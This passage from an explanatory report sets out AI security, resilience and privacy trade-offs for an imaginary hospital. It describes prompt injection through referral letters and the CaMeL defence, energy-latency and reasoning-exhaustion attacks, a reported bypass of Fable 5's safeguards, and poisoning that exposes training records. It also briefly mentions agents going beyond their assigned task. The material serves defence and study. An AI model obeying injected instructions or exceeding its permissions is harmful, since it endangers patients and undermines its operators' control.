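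An input filter is a separate program that looks for malicious instructions before they reach the model. Other software marks or encodes text from untrusted sources so that the model can recognize it. Microsoft calls this "spotlighting" and combines it with filters, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Filters are easy to add and can be updated without retraining the assistant, but like the model, they have trouble telling malicious instructions from legitimate requests in referral letters. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove the request for a blood test. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of 500 letters a day would leave staff five genuine letters to check daily, which seems manageable. It is harder to catch an attacker who words an instruction like ordinary correspondence. Copilot already had a filter for prompt injection when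 Aim found EchoLeak, and the email got past it.

### Limiting what the system can do

The hospital can also plan for some attacks to get through by limiting what they can do. EchoLeak needed confidential data in the prompt, text from an outsider, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak. The hospital could give its letter-reading software access only to the chart of the patient named in the letter, and no internet connection. An injected instruction might then spoil one summary, but it couldn't collect other patients' records or send them anywhere.

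This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works against wording that nobody has seen before. But useful agents often need the dangerous permissions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out in its discussion of sandboxing that a rule allowing an agent to send emails also allows an attacker to send data in a plausible email. The hospital could ask a person to approve each message, though someone who approves 200 a day may stop reading them carefully.

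### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL is a design that keeps untrusted text away from the part of an agent that decides what to do. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to summarise a new referral letter and send the summary to the patient's consultant.

1. A "privileged" language model sees the doctor's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised, looks up the consultant and sends the summary. It never sees the letter.
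2. A "quarantined" language model reads the letter and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can check a security policy, such as a ban on sending chart data outside the hospital.

If the letter contains an instruction to email someone else, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't send an email. The program has no step for doing so either, and nothing in the letter can add one.

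In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They adapted AgentDojo to these systems and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The first column of results is for agents without CaMeL. In the second, each agent used CaMeL separately, and in the third, an extended version also protected the messages between agents.

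| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks in the second column that succeeded all did so because one agent copied untrusted text into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The extended version sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model can't read.

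These were fixed attacks too, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL that it is generally immune. Flash Lite's low rate may reflect incompetence more than security, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. The zeros for extended CaMeL are more convincing because they have a structural reason, provided the interpreter works correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the interpreter's Python-based language makes strong guarantees difficult and suggests a simpler one designed for security.

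The extra security made the agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points. The losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

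Much of the difficulty arises because the privileged model plans before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format because the model can't adjust its plan after seeing a result. Some requests conflict with the design itself. If a doctor tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the referral letter, the agent can't comply without letting the letter's text determine its actions.

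CaMeL also does not protect the content of the answer. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows and distort what the quarantined model writes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any security policies, so their zeros mean only that no attack in the benchmark made the agents carry out a malicious task. At the hospital, a malicious letter could still make the quarantined model leave an allergy out of the summary. The agent would send that summary to the right consultant, who would have to read the original letter to notice the omission.

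## Keeping AI services available and recovering from failure

Even if the imaginary hospital can stop a hijacked assistant from doing much harm, it may still have no assistant when a doctor needs one. An attack, a software fault, a failure at a supplier or a government order can interrupt an AI service. The hospital has to keep the wards working during the interruption and then restore a system it has good reason to trust.

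### When a running service is useless

If the assistant's page doesn't load, a doctor will phone the help desk within minutes. A failure can go unnoticed for much longer when the service still runs but no longer works properly. The assistant might return blank summaries, take four minutes to write each summary, or refuse half of all questions after a filter update. It might also lose its connection to the pharmacy database and write fluent summaries that list no medicines. Monitoring software that checks only whether the server responds wouldn't detect any of these failures.

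The boundary between availability and integrity is blurred. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) notes that poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy may count as an attack on availability in some contexts. In practice, staff turn to something else on their own if the hospital's assistant stops responding, but if it gives bad answers, somebody first has to switch it off because staff will otherwise go on using it.

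The hospital should therefore count usable answers instead of hours of uptime. If the server is up 99.9% of the time but 4% of summaries arrive too late or lack the medicines, only about 95.9% of requests get a usable answer. A program can test for this by requesting a summary of a fictional patient every five minutes and checking that her penicillin allergy appears within 20 seconds. The test would catch slow answers, blank answers and a broken chart search, though it could miss a fault that affects only some patients.

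### Inputs that make a model compute for longer

Attackers traditionally overwhelm a server by flooding it with requests. An energy-latency attack needs far fewer requests because each input makes the model compute for much longer than usual.

Shumailov and colleagues called such inputs "sponge examples" because they soak up energy. Their attack works because two inputs of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. In a translation model, one misspelling increased a rare 16-letter word from four tokens to seven. Some chips also save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces few zeros uses more energy.

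The researchers found sponge examples either by using the model's weights or by timing its responses. Language models often took about 30 times as much time and energy as usual, while the increases were smaller for image models. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from about a millisecond to six seconds. Some inputs heated the graphics chips until they automatically slowed down to prevent damage, and a few crashed the chips' software.

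Attackers can also make the model slow. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues interfered with training so that a model used more time and energy on every input, which nearly cancelled the benefit of specialised hardware. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a method that achieves a similar effect by altering the weights after training. The hospital can check a downloaded model for this by comparing its speed with published figures.

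### Reasoning models

These early results are now mostly of historical interest, because reasoning models have made the problem larger. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. The length of this reasoning depends on the input, and the model may reason at great length even about 2 + 3, as *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

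In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid distracting problems in material that models would read while answering other people's questions. On three sets of questions, reasoning models used up to 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens as usual, though their answers remained correct. Coding agents used up to 17 times as many. If a malicious referral letter slowed the hospital's assistant 46-fold, a summary that normally takes five seconds could take nearly four minutes, and the doctor would see nothing wrong except the delay.

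A filter for difficult material might not help. Three models averaged about 8,900 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but more than twice as many on a simple kind of logic puzzle.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who type the question themselves. They trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that lead to very long reasoning, and tested the prompts on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models produced an average of 18,759 tokens per answer, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. At the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, one such answer would cost about $5. Many chatbot operators charge users a flat fee, so the operator would bear that cost.

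Genuine competition mathematics problems led to about 11,900 tokens in the same tests, which helps explain why the attack is hard to detect. On one model, combined input and output filters barely distinguished the two, flagging 1.6% of the longest attack prompts and 1.1% of the genuine problems.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were malicious. They varied the maximum answer length, measured in thousands of tokens (K).

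| Maximum length | Normal requests per minute, no attack | Normal requests per minute, under attack | Fall | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

The simulation probably isn't a good guide to the exact loss on a commercial service. Its server handled one request at a time, whereas real ones handle many together, and the normal requests were short factual questions. The malicious requests also replaced 10% of the normal ones, so normal traffic would have fallen by that much even if the replacements had been harmless. But the attackers' share of computing time rises steadily with the maximum length, which the operator controls.

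### Quotas, timeouts and spending limits

Kumar and colleagues found existing defences against their attack largely ineffective or damaging to the model's performance. Fixed limits have the advantage that they work without anyone recognising the attack. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls the absence of such limits "unbounded consumption". The hospital could use several kinds:

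- **A maximum length** stops the model after a set number of tokens. The working comes first, so a model that reaches the limit may not have written any of its answer.
- **A timeout** ends a request after a set time. It has to stop the computation as well as closing the user's window, or the server will keep working on an answer that nobody will read.
- **A quota** limits each account. It should count tokens, because 20 requests may mean 10,000 tokens from an ordinary patient and 400,000 from an attacker. With a quota of 30,000 a day, the patient would never notice it and the attacker would get one or two long answers.
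- **A spending limit** stops the service when the bill reaches a set amount. This protects the budget, but an attacker can run up the bill on purpose and so cut off everyone else.

Because of that last problem, the hospital should give the patient portal and the wards separate budgets. It can also reserve computing power. If the server can handle 50 requests at once and the portal is limited to five, an attack through the portal can't take more than a tenth of the server's slots, however long the answers are.

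Account quotas work badly against a malicious letter because the resource-heavy request comes from the doctor who opened it. A quota would lock out that doctor and leave the letter in place for the next doctor. A limit on each task works better, combined with a rule that sets the letter aside after it causes one or two timeouts.

### Ordinary outages

Many interruptions involve no attacker. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region took down many online services, including the AI search engine Perplexity. On 18 November, a failure at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users.

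Cloudflare traced its failure to an automatically generated file that had grown too large for its software, though its engineers had first suspected an attack. A hospital can also easily mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Its response might then include cancelling passwords and disconnecting systems, which would prolong the fault. Staff can still move to a fallback straight away, without knowing the cause.

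### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A supplier can also withdraw a model that works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the best-known case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of security partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

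The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after about 18 days.

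Customers had almost no warning. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on the day it took effect and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers who had kept an older setup could return to it. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer than those who dealt with Anthropic directly.

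Fable 5 also came back on different terms. Until 7 July, customers on several subscription plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on it, and after that date they needed usage credits. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. When this happens, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, therefore warned businesses not to expect everything to work as before. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have needed to retest it.

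The imaginary hospital runs a downloaded model, so its developer couldn't have switched it off in this way, although the owner of the rented servers could. The suspension gives anyone who relies on a hosted model a reason to plan for outages of weeks as well as hours. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between Anthropic and the government as a fragile truce, so customers can't rule out another suspension.

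### What a second provider adds

Availability is often given as the percentage of time that a service works. A provider with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year. If the hospital can use either of two such providers and their failures are independent, it loses service only when both are down:

1 − (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.999975, or 99.9975%

That is about 13 minutes a year. But suppose requests to both providers go through the same login system, which works 99.9% of the time. The assistant can't work when the login system is down, so the total can never exceed 99.9%, however many providers the hospital adds. The exact figure is

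0.999 × 0.999975 ≈ 0.99898, or about 99.9%

The hospital would be without its assistant for about nine hours a year, nearly all of it because of the login system. Improving the login system would help more than paying for a third provider.

Shared components can be hard to see. The two providers may rent servers in the same region or use the same network company. A customer who bought Fable 5 through both Amazon and Google lost access through both during the suspension, because they supplied the same model. The hospital's own internet connection and chart database are also shared components.

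One provider's failure may also cause the other to fail, if all its customers move there and overload it. If the second provider is down for 10% of the time that the first is down, the hospital loses both for about 4.4 hours a year instead of 13 minutes. Changing providers also takes time. With twenty failures a year and ten minutes for each changeover, the hospital loses more than three hours.

No one could have predicted an 18-day suspension from these percentages, and such a suspension alone lowers a year's availability to about 95%. Providers' past records consist mainly of short technical faults, so they are of little use for predicting rare events of another kind.

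### Degrading gracefully

To degrade safely, the hospital has to decide in advance what staff will use when the full assistant isn't available.

| Mode | When the hospital uses it | What staff have |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | All tests pass | The full assistant, with chart search |
| Reduced | The main model is slow or unavailable | A smaller model that writes short summaries; the patient portal is closed |
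| Search only | No model is available, or staff don't trust the answers | The chart and recent letters, with no generated text |
| Manual | The chart search has failed too | Letter templates, telephones and printed medication lists |

Software can make the first change automatically, often with a circuit breaker, which counts recent failures. If, say, five of the last 20 requests have failed, the circuit breaker stops sending requests to the main model and sends them to the smaller one. After a minute it sends the main model a single test request, and it switches back only if the test succeeds. Without a circuit breaker, every doctor would wait for a timeout before getting an answer from the smaller model, and the repeated attempts would add load to a server that was already failing.

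A person should decide when to stop using generated text altogether, because that depends on whether the answers are safe, and the circuit breaker detects only whether they arrive. The screen should also show which mode is in use. A smaller model may miss things that the main one usually catches, and a doctor who doesn't know about the switch will trust the smaller model too much. The hospital has to test the smaller model in advance on the same fictional patients.

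The number of staff limits how much work the manual mode can handle. Suppose the hospital writes 200 discharge letters a day, and each takes five minutes with the assistant and 20 minutes without it. A day without the assistant then adds 50 hours of work. Doctors might manage that for a day by postponing routine letters, but an 18-day interruption would add 900 hours. For anything longer than a day or two, the plan needs a list of urgent letters and either extra staff or a second model.

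Staff also need to practise working without the assistant, since a newly qualified doctor may never have written a discharge letter on their own. The hospital could run one shift a quarter in manual mode. This would also let it check whether the printed medication lists are up to date and whether staff can find them.

### Rolling back to a known version

If an update caused the problem, the quickest fix is usually to roll back to an earlier version that worked. That version includes more than the weights, because the assistant's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the filters, the search index, the surrounding software and settings such as the maximum length. The hospital should save all of these together under one version number. Otherwise, a rollback could combine last month's weights with this month's prompt, which nobody has tested together.

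Customers of hosted models have less control. They can save their own prompts and settings, but providers retire old models, so the version a customer wants to go back to may no longer exist.

A backup is useful only if staff can restore it, which they can check by trying. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. The search index for ten years of letters might take far longer to rebuild, and staff may discover that the only copy of a password was on the server that failed. A full test would restore everything on an empty machine, run the fictional patients through it and record how long each stage took.

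### Why a restored service may still be compromised

Restoring service doesn't restore integrity if the backup already contains the attacker's changes. Suppose a contractor begins planting false letters in the hospital's records in March, the hospital fine-tunes the assistant on those records in April, and staff notice strange drug recommendations in September. If the hospital restores the August version from its monthly backups, the assistant will be running again within the hour but will make the same recommendations, as would any version saved since the fine-tuning.

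Checking the backup's cryptographic fingerprint wouldn't reveal the problem, because the hospital took the fingerprint in August, after the poisoning.

The hospital therefore has to work out when the tampering began, restore a version from before that date, and add back the later changes it can verify. Until then, it may be safest to leave the assistant in search-only mode. This will be hard to stick to, since managers will want the service back and a working copy is available.

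If the hospital deletes its backups after 90 days and an attack goes unnoticed for 180, no clean copy remains. It should keep at least a few versions for longer than an attack might plausibly stay hidden. Older versions won't help if the model the hospital originally downloaded contained a backdoor, because every version will contain it too.

Replacing the model also leaves other damage in place:

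- The attacker may still have access, for example through a key that nobody cancelled, as in the LiteLLM compromise.
- False statements may have spread. If doctors saved the assistant's summaries in patients' charts, a clean model will retrieve those summaries and repeat the errors. The hospital has to find everything the assistant wrote while it was compromised.
- Actions can't always be reversed. If the assistant could send emails or cancel appointments, restoring an older version won't bring back the messages or the missed scans.

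Agents are also harder to contain. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because it can reach other tools and services. They suggested withdrawing the agent's permissions and credentials. The hospital can do that quickly only if it keeps a list of what each agent is allowed to use.

### Measuring detection and recovery

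Suppose the main model fails at 02:00. The fictional-patient test raises an alarm at 02:10, the night manager moves the wards to the smaller model at 02:25, and engineers have the main model running again at 05:00. They finish checking it at 06:30. The hospital could record the following:

| Measure | What it counts, from the start of the fault | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Until someone, or some program, notices | 10 minutes |
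| Time to fallback | Until staff have a safe alternative | 25 minutes |
| Time to recover | Until the normal service runs again | 3 hours |
| Time to verified recovery | Until tests show that the service is sound | 4.5 hours |

Time to fallback probably matters most to patients. The last measure is less common, but without it engineers have an incentive to switch the model back on before anyone has checked it.

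Recovering faster improves availability as much as failing less often does. If a service runs for an average of 199 hours between failures and takes one hour to recover, its availability is 199/200, or 99.5%. Cutting the recovery time to 12 minutes raises it to 99.9%, even though the service fails just as often. This matters because the hospital can rehearse its own recovery but can't do much about how often a cloud company's equipment fails.

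Averages can mislead, particularly for detection. If the hospital noticed nine outages within ten minutes each and one case of poisoning after 180 days, its average time to detect would be 18 days, which is far from the actual time in all ten cases. It should report outages and tampering separately and give the worst case for each. It should also set targets before an incident, including how much recent data it is willing to lose. If it backs up the search index nightly, a restored assistant could be missing up to a day of letters.

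### NIST's plans for AI incident response

Much of this is standard practice for any computer system. NIST's current guidance is Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop and sets out plans to adapt that guidance to AI. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than people can respond.

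Related documents would cover incidents involving data, models, agents, infrastructure and suppliers, in addition to the possible separate parts on attacks on AI and on harm from its unintended actions. NIST also plans voluntary principles for developers whose highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or evaluation. Other work would examine what AI systems should log, how organisations should share evidence, and how investigators can trace what an agent did. A new "community of interest" would exchange lessons and could run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident.

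The scope of AI cybersecurity incidents is still unsettled. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it deceives people or multiplies an attacker's efforts. The working definition shared by NIST and CISA covers only the first kind. Nelson also asks which real incidents would justify new guidance. The question is fair, since an AI-written phishing email may call for much the same response as any other.

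The road map has no deadlines. In the meantime, organisations can consult the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, or guidance from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI). The Japanese guidance treats incidents as inevitable and particularly emphasises detecting them, because an AI system's reasons for a decision may not be visible.

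The hospital can also follow one of the workshop's recommendations now by putting incident duties into its suppliers' contracts. A model developer or server company may hold the only logs that explain a failure, and it may have no duty to hand them over unless a contract requires it. The hospital could require its server company to report any incident within four hours, keep the relevant logs for a year, allow an audit and name a contact who will answer the phone at night.

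## Where the three properties conflict

If the imaginary hospital's server company keeps a year of logs, investigators can trace old attacks, but a thief can also steal a year of patients' charts. Many measures that improve security, resilience or privacy have side effects like this. Vassilev (2025) says in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that it is impossible to maximise every attribute of trustworthy AI at once, so organisations have to set priorities.

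A few of these conflicts are impossible to remove because they follow from mathematics. Others come from developers' current methods, which may improve, or from design choices, which the hospital can change.

### Private training and small groups

Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that this can reduce accuracy much more for small groups than for large ones. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Private training reduced accuracy from 99% to 98% on the digit 2, but from 97% to 77% on the digit 8.

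A typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. These gradients were large because the model was bad at recognising 8s. Clipping therefore shrank them the most, and the noise obscured much of what remained. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was still 93%. Longer training did not close the gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both of which were rare in their training data.

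Other researchers suggested in 2023 that the problem arises mainly when developers reuse settings that suit ordinary training, such as the size of the training step. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the datasets. Choosing settings specifically for private training narrowed the gap on two of those four and eliminated it on only one. A modified method, which scales all gradients down together instead of clipping only the long ones, didn't reliably fix the problem either. Trying many settings on the private data also leaks some information, which a strict privacy guarantee has to count.

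Mathematics explains only part of the unequal loss of accuracy. Suppose only one patient in the hospital's data has a disease, and a model trained without her letters would have a 1% chance of handling it correctly. At ε = 2 for each patient, adding her letters can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%, whatever training method the hospital uses. If the model reliably learned about the disease from her letters alone, its answers would reveal that she was in the data.

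With 500 such patients, their combined ε would be 1,000, which sets no practical limit on what the model can learn from them as a group. The large loss on 500 images of the digit 8 therefore came from the training method, not from the definition of differential privacy, and a better method could reduce it.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to slightly altered inputs, but it can also make it easier to tell which records were in the training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences and found this effect in all of them, including three that provided a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input.

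Song and colleagues measured "membership advantage", which is twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. The advantage was up to 4.5 times as high as for ordinary models on a set of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing.

The developer wants the model's answer to stay the same when someone slightly alters any image, but can only train for this on the training images. Each training image then affects the model's answers to slightly altered versions of it, and so influences the model more than it would in ordinary training. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified about 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary classifier. If an attacker guessed that an image was in the training data whenever the model classified it correctly, the attacker's advantage (the gap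 between the two accuracies) would be 0.12 against the robust model and 0.05 against the ordinary one.

These are average results, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the loss of privacy as a general trade-off. Evidence is mixed on whether private training makes models easier to fool. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), some research found that it can, but a later analysis showed that private models can also be robust.

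The same paper examines defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, such as a person's face. It reports that recent defences work by making the model rely on the fragile features that adversarial examples exploit. It proposes a method that lets developers directly trade protection against model inversion for protection against adversarial examples, or the reverse.

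The conflict seems to come from current methods and limited training data, and none of this proves that a robust model must leak. The hospital could use public images for the adversarial part of its X-ray classifier's training, so that any extra leakage would mostly concern those images. It should still run membership inference on the classifier before and after adversarial training.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

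Poisoning is an attack on integrity, but it can also damage privacy. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10's training set to test whether one particular image was in it. Poisoning raised the test's true-positive rate from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the image is in the data, a positive result raises that to about 41% without poisoning and 86% with it.

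Adding copies of the target image would not help, because the model would then recognise it whether or not the original was there. The attacker instead arranges the data so that the original makes as much difference as possible. The simplest case is a classifier that gives each new record the most common label among the five most similar training records:

1. The attacker adds four copies of the target record, two with the correct label and two with a wrong one.
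2. The attacker adds a fifth, slightly different record with the wrong label.
3. If the target was already in the data, the five closest records are the target and its four copies. Three of the five have the correct label, so the classifier answers correctly.
4. If the target wasn't there, the fifth poisoned record takes its place. Three of the five now have the wrong label, so the classifier answers wrongly.

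Neural networks don't allow such a perfect test, but the principle still applies. The effect is largest for ordinary records, which are otherwise the hardest to identify. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested a related attack on newer language models, fine-tuned on about 5,000 contributed questions and answers. Each of the attacker's examples consisted of a request for a question on some topic, followed by a question on that topic. This taught the model to produce other contributors' questions when asked. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in the strongest case. In the weakest case, 100 examples raised it only from 1.19%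 to 1.28%. The best filter caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and most of what it flagged was harmless.

The questions were about mathematics and coding, so these percentages don't predict how often a patient's letter would leak. But if the hospital fine-tuned its assistant on conversations from the patient portal, any patient could add poisoned examples to the training data. Training only on the assistant's replies would reduce the leakage of patients' own messages, but even then, poisoning increased that leakage in most of Furukawa and Oprea's tests.

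Poisoning can also mislead an auditor. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) used it to make existing membership tests perform well below random guessing.

So far, one failure has caused another, and a hospital that keeps poisoned data out improves both integrity and privacy. The properties conflict when three hospitals train a model together with secure aggregation, because the coordinator can't see any single hospital's update and therefore can't check it for poisoning. This conflict follows from the design, and the hospitals could let an auditor they all trust inspect the updates. Differential privacy is another remedy, because its guarantee holds even if someone has poisoned the other records, but it may again reduce accuracy for small groups.

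### Logs and the ChatGPT orders

Investigators may need the full text of old prompts to trace a hidden instruction. The longer the hospital keeps that text, the more people may obtain it, including through the courts. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a New York court is now hearing the case together with similar claims from other publishers and authors.

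The New York Times asked the court to make OpenAI keep all ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company fought this and restored users' control over their chats. The two sides then disputed which of the saved conversations OpenAI had to hand over.

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the other conversations irrelevant and said disclosing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decided that the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's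 answers compete with the publishers' work.

On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material to be sufficient safeguards. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. OpenAI says it has complied with the order.

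In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and hidden its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also complained that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

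Removing names is probably the weakest of the judge's three safeguards, because language models can identify many people from the remaining details. The restrictions on who may see the conversations and how those people may use them matter more. Heavier redaction would protect users better, but the publishers' complaint suggests it can also destroy the evidence.

Much of this conflict depends on how the system is designed. The hospital can detect floods of requests and unusually long answers from account numbers, times and token counts, without keeping text. It could keep those records for a year and full prompts for 30 days. At 1,000 prompts a day, that would leave 30,000 prompts exposed at any time instead of 365,000. But if staff discovered an attack after 180 days, they could not read the prompt that caused it. A court could also order the hospital to keep prompts for longer than 30 days.

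### Open weights

A model with downloadable weights can improve both privacy and resilience. The hospital could run it on its own machines, so no outside company would receive the charts and the developer could not switch the model off as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The drawback is that nobody can fix or recall every copy. Microsoft could repair the EchoLeak flaw for every customer at once. If someone finds a similar flaw in the hospital's model, the developer can publish a new version, but the hospital has to notice the update, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Other users may never update, and attackers can keep the old weights to study or misuse.

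Downloaded weights can also threaten the privacy of data that the hospital adds later. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes "privacy backdoors", in which an attacker makes a model memorise certain records and then publishes the model. If the hospital's fine-tuning data contains one of those records, the model continues to predict it well, but otherwise the model partly forgets it. This difference makes membership inference easier, even if the hospital checked its data.

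Vassilev calls scanning weights for a model's behaviour "meaningless", but also recommends scanning downloaded models. The two statements are compatible if the second scan looks for malicious code in the file rather than for a backdoor.

The developer chooses whether to publish the weights but can't reverse that choice once others have copied them. The hospital has more freedom because it can use a hosted model for normal work and keep a tested open model for outages, though the hosted provider would still receive patient charts.

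### How the hospital could justify its choice

NIST says analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. The right choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants the decision to be "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". The hospital therefore needs to record its reasons as well as its test results.

Suppose the hospital compares ordinary and private fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the assistant omits something important from 4% of summaries for patients with rare diseases and 3% for everyone else. After private fine-tuning, the figures are 12% and 4%. If 2% of patients have rare diseases, the overall rate rises only from about 3.0% to 4.2%, which hides most of the harm to patients with rare diseases. The record should give the results for each group.

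Patients with rare diseases may also benefit most from private training, because unusual letters are easier to identify in the training data. The hospital should ask some of these patients which risk worries them more, and record the alternatives it considered. For example, it could leave their letters out of the training data, so that the model couldn't memorise the letters but couldn't learn from them either. Or it could use private fine-tuning and have a doctor check every summary for these patients against the chart.

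The record might contain entries like these:

| Decision | Reason | Who bears the cost | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning, with ε = 2 for each patient and extra checks for rare diseases | A leaked letter can't be taken back, but a doctor can correct a summary | Patients with rare diseases, and the doctors who check their summaries | The checks miss an important error, or a better training method appears |
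| Full prompts kept for 30 days, usage records for a year | Staff expect to find most attacks within a month | Patients, if someone obtains the prompts or an older attack goes unexplained | An investigation fails because the text is gone |
| An open model on the hospital's own machines | Charts stay in the hospital, and no supplier can withdraw the model | The hospital's engineers, who have to install and test every fix | The developer stops publishing fixes |

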